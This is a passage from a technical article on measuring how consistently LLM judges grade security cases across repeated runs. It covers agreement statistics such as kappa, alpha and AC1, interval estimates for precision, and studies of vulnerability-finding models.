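The formula also shows that the share of fixtures with at least one flip rises with the number of runs. If the judge had a 1% chance per run of returning the minority verdict on each fixture, about 5% of the fixtures would show a flip in five runs and 18% in 20. A report should therefore state the number of runs and whether it is counting fixtures that ever flipped or individual verdicts that differed. *Jagged Judges* describes its repeat rate both ways, so its range of 1.1% to 11.7% could refer to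 either.

### How many runs to choose

Yagubyan's study is often useful for planning because it ran 50 trials per task, enough to show what fewer would have missed. A single verdict matched the judge's majority verdict across all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. A majority vote of three trials matched it about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 trials. On the 15 unstable tasks, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and even 50 were not enough for 95%.

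The figure of 11 shouldn't become a rule for security judges. The study used questions about writing, reasoning, coding and similar subjects, with no security cases. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, which makes flips more likely, and randomised their order in each trial. A judge that always picked the first answer would therefore have seemed to choose at random, and GPT-4o-mini did tend to pick the first answer. This problem can't arise when a security judge grades one reply at a time.

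Yagubyan's more useful suggestion is to choose the number of runs in stages, with 5 to 10 trials on every case and then 20 to 50 on the borderline ones. For a security judge, a sensible version would be five runs on the whole set, then 20 new runs on each fixture that flipped and on a random sample of those that didn't. The sample is needed because a fixture that gets the minority verdict in 10% of runs will show no flip in the first five runs 59% of the time. The team should estimate flip rates from the new runs alone, because including the first five would tend to overstate the instability of fixtures that were selected for flipping in those runs.

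### An example with 20 fixtures

Suppose a judge classifies code as vulnerable or safe. The test set has 10 vulnerable fixtures and 10 safe ones. The judge evaluates each fixture five times, once per run, and all 100 calls return a verdict.

| Correct answer | Number of fixtures | "Vulnerable" verdicts in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 8 | 5 of 5 |
| Vulnerable | 1 | 3 of 5 |
| Vulnerable | 1 | 0 of 5 |
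| Safe | 7 | 0 of 5 |
| Safe | 2 | 2 of 5 |
| Safe | 1 | 5 of 5 |

The verdicts are unanimous on 17 fixtures and mixed on three. Five runs are enough to show that those three are unstable, but too few to estimate precisely how unstable they are. For the vulnerable fixture that the judge flagged in three of the five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of a "vulnerable" verdict runs from 15% to 95%. An engineer who needs to know whether the judge would normally catch this bug would have to run that fixture more times.

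### When more fixtures help more than more runs

More runs don't help much if the question is how the judge will do on code outside the set. Suppose the team wants to estimate the share of all incoming code that the judge would flag, and treats the 20 fixtures as a random sample of that code. Its estimate varies for two reasons: another sample would contain different code, and another run would produce different verdicts. With $N$ fixtures and $K$ runs, the variance of the estimate is

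$$\frac{B}{N} + \frac{W}{NK}$$

Here $B$ is the variance between fixtures in their chance of a positive verdict, and $W$ is the average variance between runs on the same fixture. Extra runs shrink only the second term, while extra fixtures shrink both. In the example, $B$ is about 0.21 and $W$ is about 0.036, because most fixtures always get the same verdict. The table shows the resulting standard error, which is the square root of the variance.

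| Fixtures | Runs | Calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 10.5 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 10.4 points |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 6.8 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |

Making ten times as many runs hardly changes the standard error. Using the original 100 calls on 100 different fixtures halves it, but the team then could not measure self-agreement, which requires at least two runs per fixture.

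Fixtures cost more than calls, however, because somebody has to work out the correct answer. If preparing a fixture costs as much as $c$ calls, the total cost is $N(c + K)$, and the number of runs that gives the smallest variance for a given budget is

$$K = \sqrt{\frac{cW}{B}}$$

Suppose a fixture takes a developer 15 minutes and costs $15, and a judge call costs 12 cents, the top of the range that Du and colleagues found for alarms at Tencent. Then $c$ is 125, and the formula gives between 4 and 5 runs. Cheaper calls or a less stable judge would justify more runs. Feng and colleagues derive a similar criterion for dividing a budget between items and repeats.

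A team can't know $B$ and $W$ in advance, so it makes sense to plan the main test from a small pilot. The industry consortium's *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) does this on a larger scale. It treats its first full run as a design study, estimating how much variance comes from the attacks, the target models, the judges and the human labelers in order to size the next run. In the first run, the panel of judges passed 16.4% of the replies that broke the rules and flagged 37.9% of those that didn't. The first improvement MLCommons lists for the next version is a larger set of cases with carefully checked labels.

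## Which agreement score should be reported?

No single agreement score is enough to describe how consistent a security judge is. A useful report gives the share of fixtures with unanimous verdicts, the average agreement between two runs, one score corrected for chance, the agreement on positive verdicts, and the verdicts on every fixture. In the earlier example of 20 fixtures and five runs, the four scores lie between 0.82 and 0.91, so the choice among them makes little difference, but it can matter a great deal when positive verdicts are rare.

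### Unanimous fixtures and agreeing pairs

The simplest score is the share of fixtures that got the same verdict in every run. In the example this is 17 of 20, or 85%. Atil and colleagues call this measure the total agreement rate. It means little without the number of runs, since extra runs can lower it but never raise it.

Unanimity also treats a fixture that split four to one exactly like a fixture that split three to two. Mean pairwise agreement separates them. Pick two runs at random and check whether they gave the fixture the same verdict. If $K$ is the number of runs and $r_i$ is the number of positive verdicts on fixture $i$, the share of matching pairs is

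$$A_i = \frac{r_i(r_i - 1) + (K - r_i)(K - r_i - 1)}{K(K-1)}$$

A fixture with three "vulnerable" verdicts in five runs scores (3×2 + 2×1)/(5×4), or 0.4, and so does a fixture with two. The 17 unanimous fixtures each score 1. The average over the set is therefore

$$P_a = \frac{17 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.4}{20} = 0.91$$

About 9% of the verdicts change between runs. A team that ran this judge twice on 300 alerts resembling the fixtures could expect about 27 to get a different verdict the second time.

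Pairwise agreement estimates the total agreement rate for two runs, and adding runs makes the estimate more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. If a judge says "vulnerable" 90% of the time on every fixture, pairwise agreement averages 82% regardless of the number of runs. Teams that made different numbers of runs on the same fixtures can therefore compare their pairwise agreement, but not their total agreement rates.

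### Correcting for chance

Two runs can agree by chance, especially if the judge nearly always gives the same verdict. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of two raters who each use one label 95% of the time. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 90.5% of items (0.95² + 0.05²). An observed agreement of 90% looks high but would be slightly worse than chance.

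Most chance-corrected scores have the form

$$\kappa = \frac{P_a - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_a$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative score means less than chance.

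The scores differ in how they estimate $P_e$. Cohen's kappa compares two raters and uses each rater's own rate of positive verdicts, so five runs would produce ten kappas, one for each pair of runs. Fleiss' kappa handles any number of raters and pools their rates. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, points out that Fleiss extended an older score, Scott's pi, rather than Cohen's kappa. Pooling suits repeated runs because they all come from the same judge, so there is no reason to give each run its own rate.

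In the example, 52 of the 100 verdicts are "vulnerable". Two verdicts drawn at random from that pool would match about half the time:

$$P_e = 0.52^2 + 0.48^2 = 0.5008 \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{0.91 - 0.5008}{1 - 0.5008} = 0.82$$

Krippendorff's alpha reaches almost the same number by counting disagreements:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The observed disagreement $D_o$ is the share of pairs that don't match, here 0.09. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the chance that two verdicts drawn from the whole pool differ. Because the second draw comes from the 99 verdicts that remain,

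$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 52 \times 48}{100 \times 99} = 0.504 \qquad\qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{0.09}{0.504} = 0.82$$

To four decimal places, Fleiss' kappa is 0.8197 and alpha is 0.8215. They differ only because alpha uses 99 instead of 100 for the second draw. Haldar and Hockenmaier print a version of alpha without this adjustment. For yes-or-no verdicts, that version is identical to Fleiss' kappa when every fixture has the same number of verdicts.

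Alpha is more flexible, however. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, compares the common coefficients and lists alpha as the only one that can handle missing ratings. Alpha also works for judges that return a grade. Fleiss' kappa treats a 1 against a 2 as the same disagreement as a 1 against a 5, while alpha can use a distance function that gives small differences less weight. A team can use either score if its judge answers yes or no and no verdicts are missing.

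| Score | Value in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous fixtures at five runs | 85% | On what share of fixtures did the verdict never change? |
| Mean pairwise agreement | 0.91 | How often do two runs give a fixture the same verdict? |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.82 | How much of the possible agreement beyond chance did the judge reach? |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.82 | The same, but also usable with grades or missing verdicts |

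### When positives are rare

Half of the fixtures in the example are vulnerable, but real security data is often much less balanced. Suppose a judge runs twice over 100 fixtures and flags very few of them.

| | Run 2: vulnerable | Run 2: safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Run 1: vulnerable** | 1 | 2 |
| **Run 1: safe** | 2 | 95 |

The runs agree on 96 fixtures, so raw agreement is 96%. But each run called 97 fixtures safe, and two runs that did so at random would agree almost as often:

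$$P_e = 0.03^2 + 0.97^2 = 0.9418 \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{0.96 - 0.9418}{1 - 0.9418} = 0.31$$

Someone who saw only the 96% would probably trust this judge, and someone who saw only the 0.31 would probably reject it. A third figure, the agreement on positives, makes the disagreement between them easier to understand. If $a$ is the number of fixtures that both runs flagged, and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that only one run flagged, then

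$$\text{agreement on positives} = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c} = \frac{2}{2 + 2 + 2} = 33\%$$

The same calculation for "safe" verdicts gives 190/194, or 98%. So the judge repeats nearly all of its "safe" verdicts, but it flagged only one of the first run's three "vulnerable" fixtures again in the second run. That is poor repeatability for a tool meant to find vulnerabilities.

With more than two runs, the formula becomes

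$$\text{agreement on positives} = \frac{\sum r_i(r_i - 1)}{(K-1)\sum r_i}$$

In the 20-fixture example this is 190/208, or 0.91, about the same as the overall pairwise agreement.

Kappa and the agreement on positives are closely related. If $p$ is the pooled share of positive verdicts, some algebra turns Fleiss' kappa into

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{agreement on positives} - p}{1 - p}$$

In the 100-fixture case this is (0.333 − 0.03)/0.97, which again gives 0.31. When positives are rare, $p$ is close to zero and kappa is close to the agreement on positives, so kappa can be low even when nearly all the verdicts match.

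It also explains why kappa is unstable on such data. Only five of the 100 fixtures ever got a positive verdict, and those five determine the score. If the second run had flagged one more of the fixtures that the first run flagged, raw agreement would have risen from 96% to 97%, but kappa would have risen from 0.31 to 0.56. A kappa from a set with only a handful of positives should be reported with the counts of positive verdicts.

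### The dispute over kappa

Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) described this problem as a paradox in *High agreement but low Kappa*, and Gwet tried to remove it. In Gwet's example, two raters look for a trait in 125 people. Both find it in 118, only the first finds it in five, only the second finds it in two, and they never both find it absent. They agree on 94.4% of the people, but the two-rater version of Fleiss' kappa is −0.03. Gwet considers this counterintuitive, because the raters seem highly reliable.

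His explanation is that kappa estimates chance agreement badly when a trait is very rare or very common. Kappa's $P_e$ treats every rating as though it might have been a guess. Gwet assumes that raters guess only on some cases and are certain, and correct, on the rest. Nobody can observe which ratings were guesses, so he estimates their share from the spread of the ratings. An even split between the two labels suggests a lot of guessing, and a very uneven one suggests little. His measure of guessing is $4p(1-p)$, which is 1 for an even split and close to 0 when nearly all ratings are the same. A guess has a one-in-two chance of matching the other rating, so chance agreement is half of that:

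$$P_e = 2p(1-p)$$

Gwet calls the resulting coefficient AC1. For the 100 fixtures, $P_e$ is 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, which is about 0.058, and AC1 is (0.96 − 0.058)/(1 − 0.058), which is about 0.96. For the 20-fixture example, where the verdicts split almost evenly, AC1 is 0.82, the same as kappa.

Gwet also argues that a reliability score shouldn't fall just because a trait becomes rare. The table shows his formulas applied to two hypothetical raters who each correctly classify 95% of positive cases and 95% of negative cases, and who make errors independently.

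| Share of cases that are truly positive | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 | 91% |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 | 66% |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 | 19% |

The raters are equally skilled in every row, but kappa falls sharply. Gwet therefore has a good case that kappa is misleading as a measure of the raters' skill.

But the last column shows that something real has changed. When only 1% of the cases are positive, each rater flags about 6% of them, and most of those flags are false alarms that the other rater doesn't repeat. Anyone who has to act on the flags will find them much less repeatable than before, and kappa reflects this while AC1 does not. (A judge that is rerun on the same fixtures tends to repeat its own errors, so its agreement on positives would usually fall less than the table suggests.)

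AC1 can also be high for a useless judge. Suppose a program ignored the code and flagged three of the 100 fixtures at random in each run. On average, its raw agreement would be 94%, its kappa 0 and its AC1 0.94. Gwet could reply that this program doesn't guess the way his model assumes, so the dispute is largely about how raters guess. AC1 assumes a fair coin toss between the two labels on a few doubtful cases, while kappa assumes random verdicts at the rater's usual rate. An unstable LLM judge could guess in either way, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

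For security work, the kind of error a judge makes matters more than how an agreement score models guessing. Suppose the raters in Gwet's example were two runs of a judge, and the rare label were "vulnerable". The runs would have flagged seven fixtures in total, but never the same one. A kappa near zero seems a fair description of those flags, and an AC1 of 0.94 does not. Kappa is therefore the better choice here, if the report also gives raw agreement and agreement on positives. AC1 adds little to these because it nearly equals raw agreement when positives are rare.

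The table also shows that a kappa applies only to the mix of cases that produced it. A team might measure a kappa of 0.81 on a balanced fixture set and then use the judge on traffic where one case in 100 is a successful attack. The kappa on that traffic could be far lower, even if the judge's error rates stayed the same.

### How much judges disagree with themselves

Haldar and Hockenmaier used alpha to measure how consistently three open-weight models repeated their own verdicts. The models were Llama 3.1 70B, a version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B. Each model judged the same material three times with the same prompt, at a temperature of 0.6. One task, SummaC, asked whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article. Another, MT-Bench, asked which of two chatbot conversations was better and allowed a tie.

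| Judge | Alpha on SummaC | Alpha on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three judges, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench cases. Its pairwise agreement must have been between 61% and 74%, because at most one of the three pairs of runs can match when the verdict isn't unanimous. The same verdicts can therefore produce an alpha of 0.56, a unanimity of 61% and a pairwise agreement of perhaps 70%. A reader who saw these figures in different papers could easily think they described different judges.

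In a third task, SummEval, the judges graded summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. All three judges were much less consistent on fluency than Qwen 3 and the DeepSeek model were on coherence and factual consistency, so a judge that grades several qualities needs a separate agreement score for each. The researchers also tried up to ten runs in early experiments and found no significant change in self-agreement. This is expected of alpha, which averages over pairs of runs, but more runs would have lowered the 61.3%.

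The scores are good evidence that self-agreement can vary widely between models, and between tasks for the same model. They don't predict how a current security judge would perform, because these judges are weaker than the best models of 2026 and none of the tasks concerned security.

### What PyRIT reports

PyRIT has a built-in test that runs its judges, which it calls scorers, on replies that people have already labeled. According to Microsoft, the main evaluation function scores each reply three times by default to measure variance. A lower-level function for testing a dataset held in memory defaults to one trial, so a team that calls it directly can't measure self-agreement unless it changes the setting.

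PyRIT treats graded and true/false scorers differently. A harm scorer returns a severity between 0 and 1, and Microsoft's *pyrit.score.HarmScorerMetrics* defines three alphas for it. Only one measures self-agreement, by comparing the scorer's own trials. The other two measure agreement among the human labelers and agreement across the human labels and the trials combined.

The example output in Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics*, a guide to the test, shows why the three agreement scores should stay separate. A GPT-4o scorer for violent content had an alpha of 0.93 across its own trials and a combined alpha of 0.85. Azure's content filter, which is a classification service and not an LLM judge, had an alpha of 1.00 across its trials but a combined alpha of 0.78.

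The combined alpha is also hard to interpret. Its definition implies that it pools every pair of scores on a reply. If so, three human labelers and three trials give 15 pairs, three of which compare the scorer with itself. With ten trials, 45 of the 78 pairs do. Adding trials of a very consistent scorer could therefore raise the combined alpha even if the scorer's agreement with the human labels doesn't improve.

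As of May 2026, the PyRIT guide listed accuracy and its standard error, precision, recall and F1 for true/false scorers, which decide whether an attack succeeded, but no alpha or other agreement score. PyRIT keeps the data needed to calculate one. Microsoft's *pyrit.score.ObjectiveScorerMetrics* includes `trial_scores`, a grid with one row per trial and one column per reply, which Microsoft recommends for analysing a scorer's variance. The number of positive verdicts in column $i$ is $r_i$, and every score in this section can be calculated from these counts. A team that uses PyRIT to measure attack success can therefore report self-agreement without making more calls if it ran more than one trial.

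### Cut-offs such as 0.8

Haldar and Hockenmaier describe 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement. In Microsoft's guide, an alpha of 0.8 or more is strong, 0.6 to 0.8 is moderate, and anything lower is weak. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017), a paper in a nursing journal, treats kappa values above 0.6 as high agreement. A score of 0.7 would be high, moderate or below the threshold, depending on which convention a team adopted.

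Human experts often fall short of 0.8 too. On SummEval, the alpha among expert annotators was 0.80 for factual consistency, 0.59 for fluency and 0.40 for relevance. These scores measure agreement between different people, which is harder to achieve than agreement with oneself, but they suggest that whether a judge meets a fixed cut-off may depend partly on how vague the question is.

The 20-fixture example has a kappa of 0.82 and would pass a threshold of 0.8, but 20 fixtures are too few to tell whether the true value is above 0.8. Recalculating kappa with each fixture left out in turn (the jackknife) gives a standard error of about 0.10, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.6 to 1. Software may print a much narrower interval. According to *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa*, SPSS and at least one R package use a variance formula that is not valid for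 confidence intervals.

A team that needs a pass mark would do better to base it on the consequences of a changed verdict. If a person reviews every flagged alert, losing 5% of the flags in a second run may be tolerable. But if a single "safe" verdict closes an alert for good, even a kappa of 0.9 may not be enough.

### What to publish

For the 20-fixture example, a report could read: "We ran the judge five times on each of 20 fixtures, and all 100 calls returned a verdict. The verdicts were unanimous on 17 fixtures (85%). Pairwise agreement was 0.91, Fleiss' kappa was 0.82, and agreement on positives was 0.91. Of the 100 verdicts, 52 were positive." A team with missing verdicts or graded scores would report Krippendorff's alpha instead of Fleiss' kappa. Readers can tell from the number of positive verdicts whether kappa is based on many cases or only a few.

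A report should list the verdicts on each fixture alongside these scores, because none of the scores show which fixtures got mixed verdicts. Suppose a second judge had the same pattern of counts, but its three mixed fixtures were all textbook SQL injections, which it called vulnerable in three, two and two of five runs. It also flagged seven other vulnerable fixtures and two safe ones in every run, and never flagged the remaining eight safe ones. Its agreement scores would all match the first judge's, even though it called obvious vulnerabilities safe in 8 of 15 calls. No team should accept that judge, and only the results for individual fixtures would reveal the problem.

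Publishing the verdicts from each run is better than publishing only the totals. If a fixture was flagged in two of five runs, the total doesn't show whether those were the first two runs or scattered ones. When the verdicts on several fixtures change between the second and third runs and then stay changed, the most likely cause is an update to the model, in which case an average over all five runs would mix the verdicts of two different judges.

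## What does precision from a single run leave out?

Precision from a single run is one of several results the same judge could have produced. In the example of 20 fixtures, precision could be 73% or 90% on the next run with no change to the judge or the fixtures. A single figure also doesn't show which fixtures the judge got wrong, and it may be based on so few flags that precision on other code could be very different.

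### Six possible results from one judge

The judge in the example always flags eight vulnerable fixtures and one safe one. Its verdict varies on three others: it flagged one vulnerable fixture 60% of the time and each of two safe ones 40% of the time. If those shares are the true probabilities and the three verdicts vary independently, a run has six possible results.

| Unstable vulnerable fixture | Unstable safe fixtures flagged | Precision | Probability |
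|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0 | 9/10 = 90% | 21.6% |
| Missed | 0 | 8/9 = 89% | 14.4% |
| Flagged | 1 | 9/11 = 82% | 28.8% |
| Missed | 1 | 8/10 = 80% | 19.2% |
| Flagged | 2 | 9/12 = 75% | 9.6% |
| Missed | 2 | 8/11 = 73% | 6.4% |

The mean precision is 83%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points. If a team required a precision of 85%, this judge would pass in 36% of runs. In the top two rows, missing the unstable vulnerability lowers precision only from 90% to 89%, but it lowers recall from 90% to 80%.

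Some systems vary much more from run to run than others. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) tested ways of removing personal details from medical records, with five trials of each. Precision stayed between 84.0% and 84.8% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked in one pass, but ranged from 83.6% to 93.5% in a system where one agent checked another's work. With only one trial of each, the two-agent system could have looked slightly worse or about nine points better. Although the task was neither judging nor security, the result is a good reason to measure the spread for each judge separately.

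### The same precision with different verdicts

The counts in the example don't fix the order of the verdicts. The five runs could have gone like this, with A and B as the two unstable safe fixtures:

| Run | Unstable vulnerable fixture | Safe fixtures flagged, besides the constant one | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flagged | A | 9/11 = 82% |
| 2 | Flagged | B | 9/11 = 82% |
| 3 | Flagged | None | 9/10 = 90% |
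| 4 | Missed | A and B | 8/11 = 73% |
| 5 | Missed | None | 8/9 = 89% |

Runs 1 and 2 have the same precision, but a developer would waste time on A after the first run and on B after the second. With the same probabilities as before, two runs have a 20% chance of equal precision. In 30% of those cases, they flag different fixtures.

Wu, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research saw the same thing on a much larger scale in *The History Is the Detector* (2026). They had GPT-5 mini decide whether each of 8,115 locations in Pillow, a Python image library, contained a bug, and repeated this ten times. Because the locations were the same in every run, this is close to a test of a judge. Each run flagged between 125 and 147 locations. Two runs flagged 131 each, but one included eight locations that no other run flagged, and the other included four. Over the ten runs, the model flagged 243 different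 locations, only 56 of them every time.

The study covers one library and one main model. Nobody confirmed the flagged locations, so it gives no precision figure. The model judged candidates in small batches, and verdicts in the same batch tended to change together, which casts doubt on the assumption that verdicts vary independently. If one call covers several fixtures, precision could vary more between runs than the table of six results implies.

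Changed verdicts don't always affect the overall result. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' answers to 50 prompts ten times at temperature 0. The average flip rate was 6.4%, yet the same model won overall in all ten runs. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a language model to help classify add-on packages for AI agents as vulnerable or safe. A rerun at temperature 0 changed 11 of 200 verdicts, but the paper estimates that unstable verdicts could move its headline rate of 26.1% by only about 1.4 points, partly because the classification relied mainly on fixed patterns rather than the model.

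### What rerunning the same fixtures cannot fix

Suppose nine of the ten flags in a run are correct, giving a precision of 90%. A different set of fixtures would probably give a different precision, even if the judge never changed a verdict. The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 71% to an impossible 109%. If all ten flags were correct, the interval would have zero width.

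Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data where they knew the true value. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and the method was less reliable on smaller sets. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ flags is

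$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For nine correct flags out of ten, it runs from about 60% to 98%. For 90 out of 100, it runs from 83% to 94%. Both intervals assume that the flags are a random sample of those the judge would raise in real use, so they don't cover the error from a fixture set with an unrealistic mix of cases.

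The Wilson formula doesn't work for F1 because F1 isn't a simple proportion. Bowyer and colleagues instead draw many plausible sets of probabilities for the four outcomes (true and false positives and negatives) and calculate F1 for each set. A run with nine true positives, one false positive and one false negative has an F1 of 90%, and this method gives an interval of about 63% to 95%.

Pooling runs makes the interval too narrow, because the Wilson formula treats repeated flags on one fixture as separate evidence. In the example, 43 of the 52 flags from five runs were correct, which gives an interval of 70% to 91%. Fifty runs with the same shares would give 79% to 86%. But all 52 flags came from 12 fixtures. If each fixture counts as one unit, the standard error is about 10 points, and more runs would hardly reduce it.

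*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between runs, from data noise, the variation from the choice of questions. A team can ignore data noise if it cares only about its fixtures, such as 20 past attacks that its judge must continue to recognise, but not if it wants to know how the judge will do on new attacks or code.

### How a useless prompt change can look like an improvement

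Suppose the team rewrites the judge's prompt, runs the new version once and compares its precision with that of one earlier run. Even if the rewrite had no effect, the new version has a 40% chance of showing higher precision than the old one, given the six probabilities above. It has a 31% chance of showing precision at least five points higher and a 10% chance of at least ten points higher.

Trying several prompts and keeping the best makes the problem worse. If a team runs five equally good prompts once each, there is a 70% chance that at least one scores 90% precision. The best of the five results is 89% on average, although each prompt's true mean is 83%. The chosen prompt will probably do worse in its next run, and the team may wrongly blame a model update.

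Other kinds of evaluation have the same problem. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at a standard set of software problems. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, so a reported improvement of two or three points could be noise.

Averaging precision over more runs makes it less likely that variation between runs will be mistaken for an improvement. For the example judge, the table shows roughly how large a difference in mean precision must be before this variation is unlikely to explain it.

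| Runs of each version | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 points | 15 points |
| 5 | 3.5 points | 7 points |
| 20 | 1.7 points | 3.4 points |

Both versions should judge the same fixtures. Hard fixtures then tend to lower both scores, so much of the data noise cancels out when the team compares results fixture by fixture. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. To be told apart, two models that each solve about half of the problems must differ by about 11 points if the comparison treats their results as separate samples and uses one answer per problem. Comparing them problem by problem and averaging over repeated answers lowers the required difference to between 2 and 4 points. Extra runs can therefore be worthwhile in a comparison even though they add little to an estimate for one judge.

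The team should also run both versions in the same period, in case the provider updates the model. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) does this in a follow-up test of how judges respond to changes in the wording of a safety policy. It measures how often each judge changes its verdict on an identical rerun, then counts only the changes above that baseline. The same method works for a prompt rewrite. If the old judge disagrees with itself on 7% of verdicts, a new prompt that changes 8% of them has probably had little effect.

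Even a real improvement may come from a single fixture. If a new prompt stopped the example judge from flagging the safe fixture it had always flagged, mean precision would rise from 83% to 92%. Enough reruns would confirm that the gain is real on this set, but a corrected verdict on one piece of code is weak evidence that precision would rise nine points on other code.

*Proof, Not Promises*, by Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, compares three prompts for a code scanner built on Claude Opus 4.6. Block ran each prompt three times on an application with 34 known vulnerabilities. Precision was 91% for the default prompt, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, against 79% and 74% for the alternatives. The default prompt's lead is larger than the variation between runs, which a single run could not have shown, although three runs are too few to estimate that variation well.

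According to the article, the default prompt missed a serious flaw in the checking of login tokens in one of three runs, while both alternative prompts caught it every time. However, the printed results list one of the alternatives as inconsistent too. Either way, a single run could have given the wrong impression of how well a prompt detects that flaw.

### Repeated runs of models that search for bugs

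Much of the evidence from repeated runs in security work comes from models that search a codebase for vulnerabilities. These models can differ between runs in where they search as well as in what they classify as a bug, so they have more ways to vary than a judge that is given a case to assess. The rate at which their findings change is therefore not an estimate of how often a judge's verdict flips.

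In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript projects. They work for Snyk, which sells a code scanner, and used that scanner's 44 findings as the reference. In the table, an extra finding is one that didn't match the reference.

| Configuration | Precision against Snyk's scanner | Standard deviation of F1 | Extra findings | Extra findings seen in only one run |
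|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 Medium | 91.5% | 0.2 points | 5 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 High | 89.8% | 0.3 points | 6 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 Max | 69.6% | 2.2 points | 36 | 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 Medium | 62.6% | 0.9 points | 60 | 37 |
| Sonnet 4.6 High | 58.6% | 3.5 points | 54 | 25 |

Sonnet 4.6 Medium's F1 score hardly changed between runs, but 37 of its 60 extra findings appeared in only one run, so developers would have received a different list of alerts each time. Across all five configurations, 80 of the 161 extra findings appeared in one run and only 22 appeared in all five runs. Findings that matched the reference were much more stable, with 134 of 158 appearing in every run.

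The contrast may be partly due to the scoring. A finding matched the reference if it named the right type of vulnerability, even at the wrong line. But two extra findings counted as the same only if the type, file and line all agreed. If a model reported the same bug at line 40 in one run and line 41 in the next, it would count as two one-off findings.

The precision figures are also less informative than they look, because they measure agreement with Snyk's own scanner. All 25 runs on one project reported an SQL injection that the scanner had missed. Snyk (2026) says the bug is probably real, but reporting it still lowered the models' precision. The company acknowledges that using its own scanner as the reference is circular and plans to use an independent one.

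Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a similar experience in a working security team. The internet infrastructure company began by giving a model about 450 lines of instructions for auditing a repository. A single run found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and the bugs it found tended to be simpler.

Cloudflare doesn't say how many runs it combined, which matters because the total grows with every run. In the IBM test, an average run flagged 55% of the locations found in ten runs, and three runs together flagged 76%. The similar figures suggest that Cloudflare's estimate is plausible, but neither is a recall rate, because nobody knows how many bugs the code contained. Cloudflare declines to claim a recall rate for that reason.

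*Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) also reports that none of the models tested gave consistent results over three attempts at finding known vulnerabilities in web plugins, though Gemini came close.

### Does agreement matter more than one precision figure?

Agreement between runs matters more than precision if the question is whether a result will recur. A precision of 90% from one run doesn't show whether the next run would flag the same code. A developer about to close an alert because of a "safe" verdict needs to know whether the judge would repeat it, and repeated verdicts on that alert are more useful for this than any average.

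But agreement can't replace precision, because a judge may repeat its mistakes. Precision can also be used to correct a reported attack success rate, which agreement can't. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that automated judges considerably overestimated how often attacks succeeded, compared with human reviewers. The paper corrects for false positives by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. If a judge marks 50 of 100 attacks as successful, a precision of 90% implies 45 real successes among them, while a precision of 73% implies about 36. The example judge's precision could be as high as 90% or as low as 73% in a single run, so an unlucky choice of run would distort the corrected rate.

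The correction also ignores successful attacks that the judge missed. Dividing by recall puts them back:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Recall varies between runs too, so both figures should be averages over several runs. They should also come from cases with roughly the same share of successful attacks as the evaluation, because precision falls when successes become rarer.

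A report should therefore give precision next to the agreement scores, as a mean with its spread over the runs. For the five runs in the table above, it could read: "Precision averaged 83% over five runs (lowest 73%, highest 90%, standard deviation 7 points). Because the set has only 20 fixtures, the standard error for precision on similar code is about 10 points." The standard deviation describes how far the next run on these fixtures might be from the average, and the standard error describes how far the average might be from the judge's precision on similar new code.

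## How should skipped calls be counted?

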